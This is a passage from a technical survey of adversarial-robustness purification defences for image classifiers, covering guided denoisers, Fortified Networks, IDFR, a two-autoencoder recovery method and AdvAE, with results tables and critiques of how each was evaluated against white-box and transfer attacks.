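| U-net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| U-net, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

The U-nets trained on pixels and on logits have the same architecture and training images, so the loss explains the difference in their results. At ε = 16, accuracy was 55 percentage points higher with the logit loss than with the pixel loss in the oblivious test, and 16.5 points higher in the transfer test. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher with the logit loss, at half a point below the undefended classifier, compared with 1.4 points below for the pixel loss.

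The denoiser trained with the label loss did best in the oblivious test and worst of the three guided versions on clean images. At ε = 4 it scored higher on attacked photographs than on clean ones, perhaps because it was trained only on attacked images. Liao and colleagues chose the logit version as their default for its balance of clean and robust accuracy.

The guided denoisers also needed much less training than ensemble adversarial training. They used 30,000 original photographs and fewer than 30 passes through the attacked set, compared with all 1.2 million photographs and about 200 passes. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that denoising alone is much easier to learn than denoising and classification together. But the guided denoisers needed less training partly because they started with a classifier already trained on the full dataset.

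### Lower pixel error, lower accuracy

Of the two networks trained on pixel error, the U-net produced images closer to the clean ones, but the classifier was more accurate on the bottleneck autoencoder's outputs. At ε = 16 in the oblivious test, the U-net cut the mean absolute pixel error by 62%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, while the autoencoder cut it only to 0.0360. Yet the classifier got 36.7% of the autoencoder's outputs right and 13.8% of the U-net's, slightly fewer than with no defence. At ε = 4, the autoencoder's outputs were twice as far from the clean images as the attacked images were, but accuracy still rose from 14.5% to 51.4%.

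The autoencoder's pixel error was almost the same on clean photographs (0.0360) as on attacked ones (0.0359 to 0.0369). Nearly all of the error must therefore come from detail that the narrow code cannot carry, and this loss also explains why clean accuracy fell to 58.3%. Much of the attacker's fine pattern was probably lost too. The U-net's connections preserve detail from both the photograph and the attack, so this network has to recognise the perturbation to remove it.

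To find out why the U-net's small errors mattered so much, Liao and colleagues followed them through the classifier. For each layer l, they measured the relative change in the activations f_l between a perturbed image x_p and the clean one:

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

They averaged this difference over 30 images attacked at ε = 16. At the pixel level, the U-net's outputs were much closer to the clean images than the attacked images were. But the outputs' difference from the clean images grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer it was close to that of the attacked images and far above that of images with random Gaussian noise. They call this growth the error amplification effect. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the same growth in attacked images, whose feature maps have activations in regions with no relevant visual content, and counters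 it by putting denoising operations inside the classifier.

With the logit loss, the change at the top layer was close to that for random noise. This is partly expected, because the logit loss directly penalises differences in that layer. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that the remedy worked.

### A worked example of error amplification

A linear classifier is enough to show how a denoiser can remove most of a perturbation and still fail. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the classifier computes a score w·x, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means the correct class, and the clean image scores 0.5. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.05, always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by

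10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

and ends at −4.5. A denoiser then removes 80% of the perturbation, which leaves a change of 0.01 in every pixel. The squared error summed over the pixels was 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 and is now 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, a reduction of 96%. But the remaining change still matches the sign of every weight, so it shifts the score by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

and the score is −0.5. The classifier is still wrong.

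If the remaining change of 0.01 instead has a random sign at each pixel, the squared error is still 1, but most of the contributions to the score cancel. The typical shift is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is 100 times smaller than in the previous case with the same pixel error. The score stays near 0.49, and the classifier is right.

| | Squared pixel error | Typical shift in score | Score |
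|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 25 | 5 | −4.5 |
| 80% of the attack removed | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Random error of the same size | 1 | 0.01 | about 0.49 |

To get the class right, the denoiser would have to remove more than 90% of the aligned perturbation, which means cutting the squared error by more than 99%. A squared loss on the score distinguishes the two cases, since it equals 1 for the aligned error and about 0.0001 for the random one.

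In a deep network, the weights that matter change from image to image, and each layer can add to the alignment. The arithmetic is otherwise the same, and it fits what Liao and colleagues found when they plotted each denoiser's estimated perturbation against the true one and fitted a straight line. For the pixel-trained U-net the slope was below 1, so on average it left part of the perturbation in place, still pointing in the attacker's direction. A slope below 1 does not by itself indicate poor training, because a denoiser that outputs the average of the plausible clean images will also tend to underestimate the perturbation.

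### When the extra term changes the best output

The example suggests that a denoiser should be trained on both pixel error and score error. For an ideal denoiser in front of a linear classifier, however, the second term makes no difference. Take squared losses with a weight λ on the prediction term, and let the denoiser give any output c for an attacked image x′. The expected loss is

E[ ‖x − c‖² + λ(w·x − w·c)² | x′ ]

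As before, let m = E[x | x′] be the average of the clean images that could have produced x′. Because the score is linear, its average over those images is w·m. Both terms then split in the same way as the plain squared error did:

constant + ‖m − c‖² + λ(w·(m − c))²

Neither remaining part can be negative, and both are zero at c = m, so the best output is m for every λ, including λ = 0. An unrestricted denoiser that minimises pixel error already gives the best possible estimate of the score, so adding the prediction loss cannot improve it.

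Any benefit must come from conditions that this argument assumes and real systems lack, such as unlimited capacity and data. A network that cannot compute m exactly has to make some errors, and the pixel loss weights errors equally in every direction. In the worked example, w has length 1, so a prediction term with λ = 100 multiplies the penalty on squared error along w by 101 and leaves the penalty in the other 9,999 directions unchanged. The network then uses its capacity to reduce the errors to which the classifier is sensitive. With limited data, many denoisers may fit the training set about equally well in pixels, and the prediction term favours those that also get the scores right.

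A non-linear classifier also changes which denoiser output is optimal. Suppose a clean value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the corrupted input does not reveal which, and the classifier computes x². Its output on clean data is always 1. Squared pixel error is lowest at an output of 0, for which the classifier gives 0. Adding a squared prediction loss with weight λ = 2 moves the best output to about 0.87 or −0.87. The squared prediction error drops from 1 to about 0.06, while the expected squared pixel error rises from 1 to 1.75. The two losses conflict here, and λ determines how much the pixel error increases.

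The conflict can arise with Inception v3 because it is highly non-linear. The argument also fails for the absolute error that Liao and colleagues used, even with a linear classifier, because the median of a weighted sum of pixels generally differs from the weighted sum of their medians. They did not test whether the non-linearity or the absolute error accounts for the gain.

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, prove a more general result for restored signals and a fixed classifier. They limit the average distortion to D and the difference between the distributions of restored and original signals to P, then study the lowest error rate that any restoration method can reach within those limits. This error rate never rises as D or P grows, and it is a convex function of the two, so with P fixed, the first increases in D lower it at least as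 fast as later ones. The theorem allows a conflict between the three quantities but doesn't establish one in every problem, because the error rate may stay flat as the limits grow. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as proof that the three cannot all be minimal together.

If the type of corruption is known, they recommend training a classifier directly on corrupted signals, because no restoration step can lower the best achievable error rate. If the type is unknown, they recommend a fixed classifier and a restoration method chosen with classification error as an objective. Purifiers are closer to the second case, because an attacker can change the corruption at will.

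### More pixel noise than the attacked image

The guided denoisers traded pixel-level fidelity for classification accuracy. Liao and colleagues found that images cleaned by a denoiser trained with the logit loss were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the attacked images were. When they plotted the denoiser's estimated perturbation against the true one, the points scattered widely and the fitted line had a slope above 1, so the denoiser tended to subtract more than the attacker had added.

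The logit loss does not discourage this. In the worked example, a denoiser could undo the attack by moving a quarter of the pixels back by 0.2 each and leaving the rest alone. The score would return to exactly 0.5, but the squared pixel error would rise from 25 to 75. A loss on one score leaves 9,999 directions unpenalised. ImageNet's 1,000 logits constrain the output more, but far less than a loss on every pixel would.

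Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser removes some of the adversarial noise, as the correlation between the estimated and true perturbations shows, and also adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify. They call the denoiser an "anti-adversarial transformer". This raises the question of whether the added perturbation helps only the classifier that guided the training.

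The denoiser also helped networks that had not guided its training. Placing the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet raised the ResNet's accuracy in the oblivious test at ε = 16 from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% achieved by a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. On clean images, the borrowed denoiser lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the ResNet's own. In another test, a denoiser trained on 750 of the 1,000 classes raised accuracy on the remaining 250 from 15.3% to 65.7% at ε = 16. The denoiser had therefore learned something more general than a fix for one network or a fixed list of classes. It may still not have recovered the clean image, since adversarial perturbations also transfer between networks and a helpful perturbation might do the same.

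The extra noise may not matter if a system only needs a class label, but it does matter if a person looks at the recovered image or if software uses it for another task that needs information missing from the classifier's logits. Liao and colleagues trained on either pixel error or the classifier's response, never both, so their results do not show how much of the accuracy a combined loss would keep.

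### The competition and the white-box attacks

A version of the guided denoiser won the defence track of a competition that Google Brain organised in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks, and the organisers ran them against each other on 5,000 secret images, with ε between 4/255 and 16/255. The attackers had no access to the defences. Liao and colleagues entered four classifiers, each with its own denoiser trained on the feature loss, and averaged their logits. Their entry scored 0.953, where 1 means that every attacked image was classified correctly, and the runner-up scored 0.924.

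The result is not due to the denoisers alone, because two of the four classifiers had already gone through ensemble adversarial training. A single classifier trained that way, without a denoiser, scored 0.773.

Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that harmed it most. The winner's accuracy was 11.8%, so at least one team had defeated it without access to its code. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th with an overall score of 0.872. Entries were ranked by average score, which rewarded success against typical attacks more than resistance to the strongest one.

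Liao and colleagues' own "white-box" tests were oblivious, meaning that they computed the attacks on the undefended classifier, and nobody had yet published an attack through the denoiser. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reproduced the oblivious test at ε = 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. They then ran projected gradient descent on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and accuracy fell to 0% at the same ε. They point out that an attack computed on the undefended classifier has no particular reason to work on the defended one.

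Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test with the code and trained model that Liao and colleagues released. Projected gradient descent through the whole system, at ε = 4/255, again reduced accuracy to 0%. It could also make the system output any wrong class they chose 100% of the time. The attack needed no modification because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no random steps.

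Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had failed the same way on handwritten digits, and they suspected this was because it was trained without the classification objective. The guided denoiser was trained only on that objective, and it also failed. Its training set was also a fixed set of adversarial images, made without taking the denoiser into account. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) that retraining on attacks against the whole system helps only partly.

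Athalye and Carlini add that, in their experience, defences that fail white-box attacks tend to fail black-box ones as well.

Against ordinary transfer attacks, however, the guided denoiser has held up fairly well. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), three standard attacks computed on Inception v3 fooled the denoiser between 6.9% and 16.9% of the time, compared with 18.5% to 32.6% for one adversarially trained Inception v3. Researchers who develop transfer attacks still test against the denoiser. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, list it among five widely used defences. Their attack searches the compressed code of an image generator instead of the pixels, which yields smoother perturbations. Against purification-based defences, it improved on earlier attacks by up to 34.3 percentage points.

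### Putting pixel and feature terms together

An early loss with both kinds of term came from Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*. The features come from three layers of VGG-16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, rather than from the small classifier that the autoencoder protects:

Loss = α‖f₃(x) − f₃(r(x′))‖² + β‖f₇(x) − f₇(r(x′))‖² + γ‖f₁₀(x) − f₁₀(r(x′))‖² + δ‖x − r(x′)‖²

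Each subscript is a layer's position, counted back from VGG-16's output. Each weight is one divided by the number of values in its term (for example, 1/784 for the 28×28 pixels), so the loss is the sum of four mean squared errors.

Sivamani compared this design with the guided denoiser under oblivious attacks at ε = 0.2. Against 100 steps of projected gradient descent, the combined loss reached 83.0% accuracy on MNIST and the guided denoiser 83.3%. On CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28×28 greyscale, they reached 38.5% and 42.2%. Adding the pixel term brought no visible gain in accuracy, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Sivamani's autoencoder also compresses each image to 32 numbers and its guide is a different network from the classifier. The comparison also doesn't measure how faithfully the images were recovered, which is where a pixel term should help most.

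Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues (2024), in *UNICAD*, combine three terms in a system that also detects attacks and recognises unfamiliar classes. For a clean image x and a reconstruction x̂, the loss of their denoising autoencoder is

Loss = ω₁·MSE(x, x̂) + ω₂·(1 − SSIM(x, x̂)) + ω₃·(1 − cos(ψ(x), ψ(x̂)))

MSE is the mean squared pixel error. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the means, variances and covariance of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical. The third term is one minus the cosine of the angle between the images' feature vectors ψ, which come from the network the system uses for classification. This term penalises a change in the direction of the feature vector but not in its length.

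They trained the autoencoder for 20 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images and on versions perturbed with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.03 and 0.3. Their training formula adds a loss for clean inputs to a loss for attacked inputs. As printed, the second loss compares the reconstruction with the attacked image, which would reward the autoencoder for keeping the perturbation. They presumably meant the clean image, since they describe training the autoencoder to restore attacked data.

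The table gives accuracy for two feature networks, VGG-16 and the newer DINOv2.

| Test images | VGG-16 alone | VGG-16 with autoencoder | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0% | 93.1% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| Fast gradient method, ε = 0.03 | 22.6% | 78.1% | 17.3% | 88.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.01 | 0.05% | 83.6% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.3 | 32.1% | 85.8% | 0.7% | 92.7% |
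| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.0% | 83.2% | 0.8% | 93.7% |

Clean accuracy barely changed, and the autoencoder recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The attacks look uneven in strength. VGG-16 alone scored 0.05% at ε = 0.01 but 32.1% at ε = 0.3. The larger limit permits every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a well-tuned attack at ε = 0.3 would have done at least as much damage. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also don't report any attack computed through the autoencoder, the kind of test that had reduced the guided denoiser's accuracy to 0%.

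The complete system is less accurate than the autoencoder followed by an ordinary classifier. It matches each image to the most similar stored example, and sends an image to the autoencoder only if the similarity is unusually low. Its clean accuracy was 80.9% with VGG-16 and 92.9% with DINOv2, but it also detected images of a class left out of training, with an accuracy of 62.3% and 83.4% respectively.

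Lopez Pellicer and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's small drop in accuracy on clean images to the combined loss, which they say preserves an image's appearance and features. They compare the autoencoder with an earlier denoising autoencoder that reached 81.4% on clean images, but the two differ in more than the loss. They give no values for the three weights and did not train versions with a term removed, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their results therefore don't show how much the feature term contributes or how much it increases pixel error.

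## Restoring hidden-layer features instead of pixels: Fortified Networks

All the purifiers described so far return a cleaned image. Lamb and colleagues instead placed small denoising autoencoders between the layers of a classifier to repair its hidden states, the activations that one layer passes to the next. In white-box tests, these Fortified Networks were between 0.9 and 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary adversarially trained networks. In an ablation on MNIST, most of the gain came from a loss term that pulls the repaired state of an attacked image towards the state of the clean one. But changing the activation function in an ordinary adversarially trained network raised accuracy more.

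### One forward pass and the loss

At a fortified layer with hidden state h, the network adds Gaussian noise n, an encoder E compresses the sum, and a decoder D maps the code back to the shape of h:

ĥ = D(E(h + n))

The next layer receives ĥ in place of h. The MNIST classifier, for example, had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. In the tests with projected gradient descent, one autoencoder restored the 64 feature maps from the first convolution, and another restored the output of the third, from which the fully connected layer computed the ten logits. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Each autoencoder had a single hidden layer, and its decoder reused the encoder's weights.

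Training uses each clean image x together with an attacked version x′. Let hₖ and h′ₖ be their states at layer k, and let rₖ be the autoencoder there, including the added noise. The full loss is

Loss = L(F(x), y) + L(F(x′), y) + λ_rec Σₖ ‖rₖ(hₖ) − hₖ‖² + λ_adv Σₖ ‖rₖ(h′ₖ) − hₖ‖²

where F now includes the autoencoders. This is the four-term loss with distances between hidden states instead of images. The target in both reconstruction terms is the clean state hₖ. Lamb and colleagues set both λ weights to 0.01 in all their white-box tests.

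Fortified Networks trains all the weights jointly. The two classification terms update every layer and every autoencoder. The reconstruction terms for layer k update the autoencoder at that layer and everything before it, including any earlier autoencoders. They don't update later layers, because those layers aren't used to compute hₖ or its reconstruction.

Joint training also lets the classifier reduce the reconstruction terms by changing the hidden states. Suppose training halves every activation at one layer and doubles the next layer's weights on them. The logits stay the same, but the squared distance between the clean and attacked states falls to a quarter. The added noise discourages this a little, because its size is fixed and it therefore disturbs small activations more. Even so, a low reconstruction error in hidden space is weaker evidence of a good repair than a low pixel error,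 whose scale the network cannot change.

### Why hidden states might be easier to repair

An autoencoder that works on pixels has to model natural images, which is difficult even for large generative models. Lamb and colleagues expected hidden states to have a simpler statistical structure. Earlier research had found that the surface on which clean data lie becomes flatter in deeper layers, which should make it easier to identify directions that lead away from it. A small autoencoder might then be enough. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* presents this as an advantage of the design, since simple denoising autoencoders had defended raw inputs poorly.

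To test the idea, Lamb and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on MNIST and divided their reconstruction error on adversarial examples by their error on clean ones. A high ratio means the attack can be detected from the error. In hidden layers, the ratio stayed roughly constant for smaller autoencoders, but in pixel space it fell rapidly. This is good evidence that a small autoencoder can detect attacked hidden states, but less direct evidence that it can repair them.

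The best depth for the autoencoders is unclear. Abnormal states are easier to spot in deeper layers, but by then the earlier layers may have turned the attacked image into a normal-looking state for the wrong class. In the extreme case, at the softmax output, a confident prediction of the wrong digit looks just like a confident prediction for a real example of that digit. Lamb and colleagues therefore recommend fortifying several layers.

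The loss has a separate term for attacked states because some adversarial examples lie on the surface of clean data. Learning only to return states to that surface doesn't teach an autoencoder to correct these examples. The attacked reconstruction term trains it to map each attacked state to the hidden state of the original clean input.

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports a related failure with backdoors, where an attacker corrupts a model so that a visible trigger changes its output. The experiment adjusted the hidden code of a triggered image to reduce a reconstruction loss on the image. Strong adjustments stopped the model from producing the attacker's chosen label, but they also lowered accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on triggered images never rose above 0.20%, so reducing the loss could disrupt the attack without leading to the correct code.

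### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table compares Fortified Networks with adversarial training alone, under white-box attacks.

| Data and attack | ε | Adversarial training | Fortified Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign method | 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST, projected gradient descent | 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method | 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |
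| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method | 0.3 | 79.57% | 80.47% |

Lamb and colleagues used the same attack with the same settings for training and testing, so these results do not measure resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The accuracy in the last row also looks too high, since it is close to that at ε = 0.03 even though an ε of 0.3 visibly damages a photograph. The two rows use different networks, but a weak one-step attack is a more likely explanation than real robustness.

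Fortified Networks also tested an autoencoder on the input image, with its loss still computed in the hidden states, which is similar to the guided denoiser with a feature loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, this version reached 79.77% accuracy, two points below the version with autoencoders in the hidden layers.

The MNIST ablation separates the effects of the two reconstruction terms, again using the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, while a leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of that input.

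| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 96.36% |
| Fortified, no attacked reconstruction term, leaky ReLU | 96.46% |
| Fortified, full loss, leaky ReLU | 97.69% |
| Fortified, full loss, tanh | 97.97% |
| Adversarial training, leaky ReLU in all layers | 99.2% |

With the activation function held fixed, the attacked reconstruction term raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, removing about a third of the errors. Without it, the fortified network was barely better than ordinary adversarial training, so the clean reconstruction term contributed almost nothing here. The last row weakens the case for the whole design, because an ordinary network with a different activation function beat every fortified version. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their own baselines and those in earlier papers were probably too weak.

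Lamb and colleagues also report clean accuracy for a black-box test on MNIST. The attack used the fast gradient sign method on a substitute network, at an ε they do not state. Accuracy on attacked digits was 93.83% for the adversarial training baseline, 96.98% with the autoencoders but neither reconstruction term, and 97.82% with the full loss. Clean accuracy was 98.95%, 99.17% and 98.93%, respectively. Most of the gain over the baseline under attack therefore came from the extra layers. The reconstruction terms added 0.84 points under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 0.24 points.

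Later tests of the same design on CIFAR-10 used a stronger attack. Against 200 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 0.03, a small convolutional network with autoencoders reached 41.5% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for a network of the same capacity without them. At ε = 0.3 and 100 steps, accuracy with the autoencoders was 9.6%, about the same as random guessing. On two larger ResNets, the autoencoders added only 1.3 and 0.8 points against a 20-step attack. All these networks also used adversarial training, and Lamb and colleagues note that they had shown a benefit from the autoencoders only in combination with it.

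### Checking for misleading gradients

To check for gradient masking, Lamb and colleagues first compared the network's results under white-box and black-box attacks. On MNIST, the fortified network scored 97.97% in the white-box test and 97.82% in the black-box test. They found the similarity reassuring, although by their own rule the white-box score should not have been higher than the black-box score.

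They also raised the perturbation limit on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, to ε = 1, which lets an attacker replace the image entirely. Projected gradient descent succeeded once ε was large enough, whereas it would have kept failing if the gradients had been useless. This rules out severe gradient masking, but milder masking could still make the network look more robust at small ε than it is.

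The later CIFAR-10 tests measured the effect of the noise directly. Under 100 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 0.03, accuracy was 40.1% with the autoencoders and 33.4% in a network of equal capacity without them. When the attack ran with the noise switched off, accuracy with the autoencoders fell to 38.2%. The noise therefore accounted for about 2 of the 6.7 points gained.

Another version of the attack skipped the autoencoders when computing gradients, as though they returned their input unchanged. It was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 67.1%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this shortcut is effective against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly unchanged, but much less effective against diffusion-based purifiers, which alter even clean images substantially. The shortcut was probably a poor approximation of these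 autoencoders, so 38.2% is a better estimate of their robustness than 67.1%.

### IDFR: denoising the image, then correcting the features

In *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) try to preserve the accuracy on clean images that purifiers often lose. Their system, IDFR, repairs both the image and its features. A U-net, r, first denoises the image, and the classifier's encoder converts the result into features. A second network, the feature restorer R, then adjusts these features before the classifier's final stage, G, assigns a class. The restorer compresses 512 features to 32 numbers and expands them again. Training changes r and R but not the classifier.

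The denoiser's loss is cross-entropy on attacked images x′ and on clean images with added Gaussian noise, written xₙ:

L(F(r(x′)), y) + L(F(r(xₙ)), y)

To train the restorer, Li, Zhang and colleagues sort the features of each class into those that the classifier gets right, h, and those that it gets wrong after denoising, h̃. They mix the two with a random weight α between 0 and 1:

L(G(R(αh + (1 − α)h̃)), y)

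Neither loss includes a reconstruction term, so the restorer is not trained to recover the original features. Any features that G assigns to the right class give a low loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues support the mixing step with a theorem that a mixture of points in a convex hull stays in the hull. This is true of any convex set and does not imply that the restorer can correct the mixture.

The table gives accuracy without and with IDFR. The attack is the basic iterative method, a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method, at ε = 16/255. Li, Zhang and colleagues computed the attack on networks other than the one being tested.

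| Data and classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, IDFR | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, IDFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.6% | 91.2% | 30.9% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.6% | 71.8% | 29.3% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 28.2% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 36.7% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 73.1% | 71.7% | 32.1% | 65.7% |

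IDFR lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The ablation without the restorer covers only attacked images, so it doesn't show how much the restorer helped keep this drop small. On those images, the restorer raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, it raised accuracy from 73.2% to 90.0%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if they computed it on the classifier under test. They describe no attack through the denoiser or restorer, so in the terms used here the test is oblivious. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, IDFR raised accuracy from 9.5% to 82.8% against the basic iterative method and from 44.6% to 86.5% against a Carlini–Wagner attack. The second attack was not strong, since the undefended classifier still got 44.6% of images right. Like the guided denoiser's results before anyone attacked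 its whole system, these results don't show how well IDFR would withstand such an attack.

### The Lancaster method: two autoencoders and unpaired images

In *Rethinking Self-Supervised Learning for Cross-Domain Adversarial Sample Recovery*, Li, Angelov and Suri (2024) wanted to avoid using labels or matched pairs of clean and attacked images. Their method, developed at Lancaster University, uses two variational autoencoders, which add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty to keep their codes close to a standard normal distribution.

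The first autoencoder, with encoder E_C and decoder D_C, learns to reproduce 10,000 clean photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

‖x − D_C(E_C(x))‖² + 0.001·KL

Li, Angelov and Suri then freeze it and train a second autoencoder, with encoder E_A and decoder D_A, on 40,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images. Each attacked image x′ goes through a cycle:

1. The new encoder produces a code, z = E_A(x′).
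2. The frozen decoder turns the code into an image, x̃ = D_C(z).
3. The frozen encoder produces a second code, ẑ = E_C(x̃).
4. The new decoder tries to reproduce the attacked image, x̂′ = D_A(ẑ).

The loss for this stage is

‖x′ − x̂′‖² + ‖z − ẑ‖² + 0.001·KL

At test time, the recovered image is D_C(E_A(x′)), the image from the second step. The method therefore repairs a code but still produces a viewable image.

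No loss term compares the recovered image with the clean original, and no classifier takes part in training. The first term works against the method's purpose because it rewards recovered images that keep traces of the attack. The last decoder needs information about the perturbation to reproduce the attacked image exactly, and it can get that information only through the recovered image. Any cleaning must therefore come from the 64-dimensional code and the frozen decoder, which has learned to produce only clean photographs.

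Li, Angelov and Suri evaluated the method on 10,000 images from ImageNet-R, which has artistic and other unusual renditions of ImageNet classes. They report a recovery rate, the share of pixels recovered correctly, rather than a classifier's accuracy, so it is unknown how much clean accuracy a classifier would keep. The recovery rate was 87.9% on clean images. Across seven attacks, it averaged 70.1% when training and testing used the same attack and 68.4% when they used different ones.

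The recovery rate is hard to interpret. Li, Angelov and Suri do not say how close a pixel must be to count as correct, and they describe comparing the recovered image with the input. If the input is an attacked image, copying the perturbation would raise the rate. The rate was also lower for the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.008 (65.9%) than for projected gradient descent at ε = 0.01 (80.0%), although the first attack has the smaller limit.

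The Fortified Networks experiments included no attack on the autoencoders themselves. Their projected gradient descent attack used a step size of 0.02, twice the perturbation limit of 0.01, so it could not make the small adjustments that normally make this attack strong.

### A repair that fits one classifier

Hidden features have meaning only within the classifier that computes them. Shuffling the units in one hidden layer of a trained network, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's answers unchanged, but an autoencoder trained on the old order now receives the features in the wrong places. Separately trained networks differ by far more than the order of their units. A pixel-space denoiser avoids this problem because all image classifiers take the same kind of input. Liao and colleagues' denoiser helped a ResNet that had not guided its training.

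Li, Zhang and colleagues say that both parts of IDFR transfer between classifiers, but they report no test of a restorer trained for one classifier and used with another. Fortified Networks are tied even more closely to one model because the autoencoders and the classifier are trained together. Replacing the classifier means retraining the autoencoders.

A Fortified Network repairs hidden-layer features and does not produce a recovered image, so an operator cannot see what the repair changed and other software cannot use the result. Pixel error and image-similarity scores do not apply either. Researchers can judge the repair only by the classifier's accuracy or by distances between features, whose scale depends on the network.

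In return, the autoencoders do not have to reproduce detail that the classifier ignores, and they can be small. Lamb and colleagues say they add little computation compared with adversarial training, and used only two fortified layers in their ResNets. An operator can also use the reconstruction error at those layers to detect unusual inputs.

Some newer purifiers clean a compressed code without tying it to a classifier. *DBLP* (2025) encodes the attacked image, adds noise to the code and purifies it, using maps of the image's edges as a guide to its content. The result is an image, which a separate classifier labels.

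## Training both losses against attacks on the whole system: AdvAE and JATP

Liao and colleagues trained the guided denoiser on attacks computed against classifiers alone, and a white-box attacker later reduced its accuracy to zero. In 2019 Li and colleagues introduced AdvAE, which attacks the autoencoder and classifier together at every training step and updates the autoencoder on the result. Under white-box projected gradient descent on MNIST, AdvAE reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 1.3% for the guided denoiser. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 43.6% and 9.7%, but AdvAE lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.2% to 63.5%. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues showed that a purifier can also weaken a classifier that was robust on its own, and proposed joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP) to counter this.

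### The min-max objective

AdvAE puts an autoencoder r in front of a pretrained classifier F and freezes F. Its starting point is the adversarial training scheme of Mądry and colleagues, applied to the autoencoder's weights only. Li and colleagues found that training on this objective alone could lower clean accuracy, so they added a reconstruction loss on clean images:

minimise over r: E[ max over allowed δ of L(F(r(x + δ)), y) + λ·D(r(x), x) ]

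In the four-term loss, this gives attacked prediction a weight of 1, clean reconstruction a weight of λ, and the other two terms a weight of 0, so no term compares the recovered version of an attacked image with the original. For D, Li and colleagues used cross-entropy, which treats pixel values between 0 and 1 as probabilities and is lowest when r(x) equals x.

One training iteration on CIFAR-10 has five steps:

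1. Take a batch of clean images x with their labels y.
2. Attack F(r(x)) with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Each step moves every pixel by up to 2/255, and the total change stays within 8/255. The gradient passes through both networks.
3. Run the attacked images through r and F, and compute the cross-entropy against y.
4. Run the clean images through r, and compute D(r(x), x).
5. Add the two losses, with weight λ on the second, and update the weights of r.

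The next iteration attacks the updated autoencoder, so the training images keep changing as its weak points change. Training takes a lot of computation because each update needs ten extra forward and backward passes through both networks. On MNIST, each update needs forty extra passes, with steps of 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.3.

A linear approximation shows what the inner maximisation adds. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, and let J again hold the derivatives of the autoencoder's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a small limit ε on each pixel,

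max L(F(r(x + δ)), y) ≈ L(F(r(x)), y) + ε·‖Jᵀg‖₁

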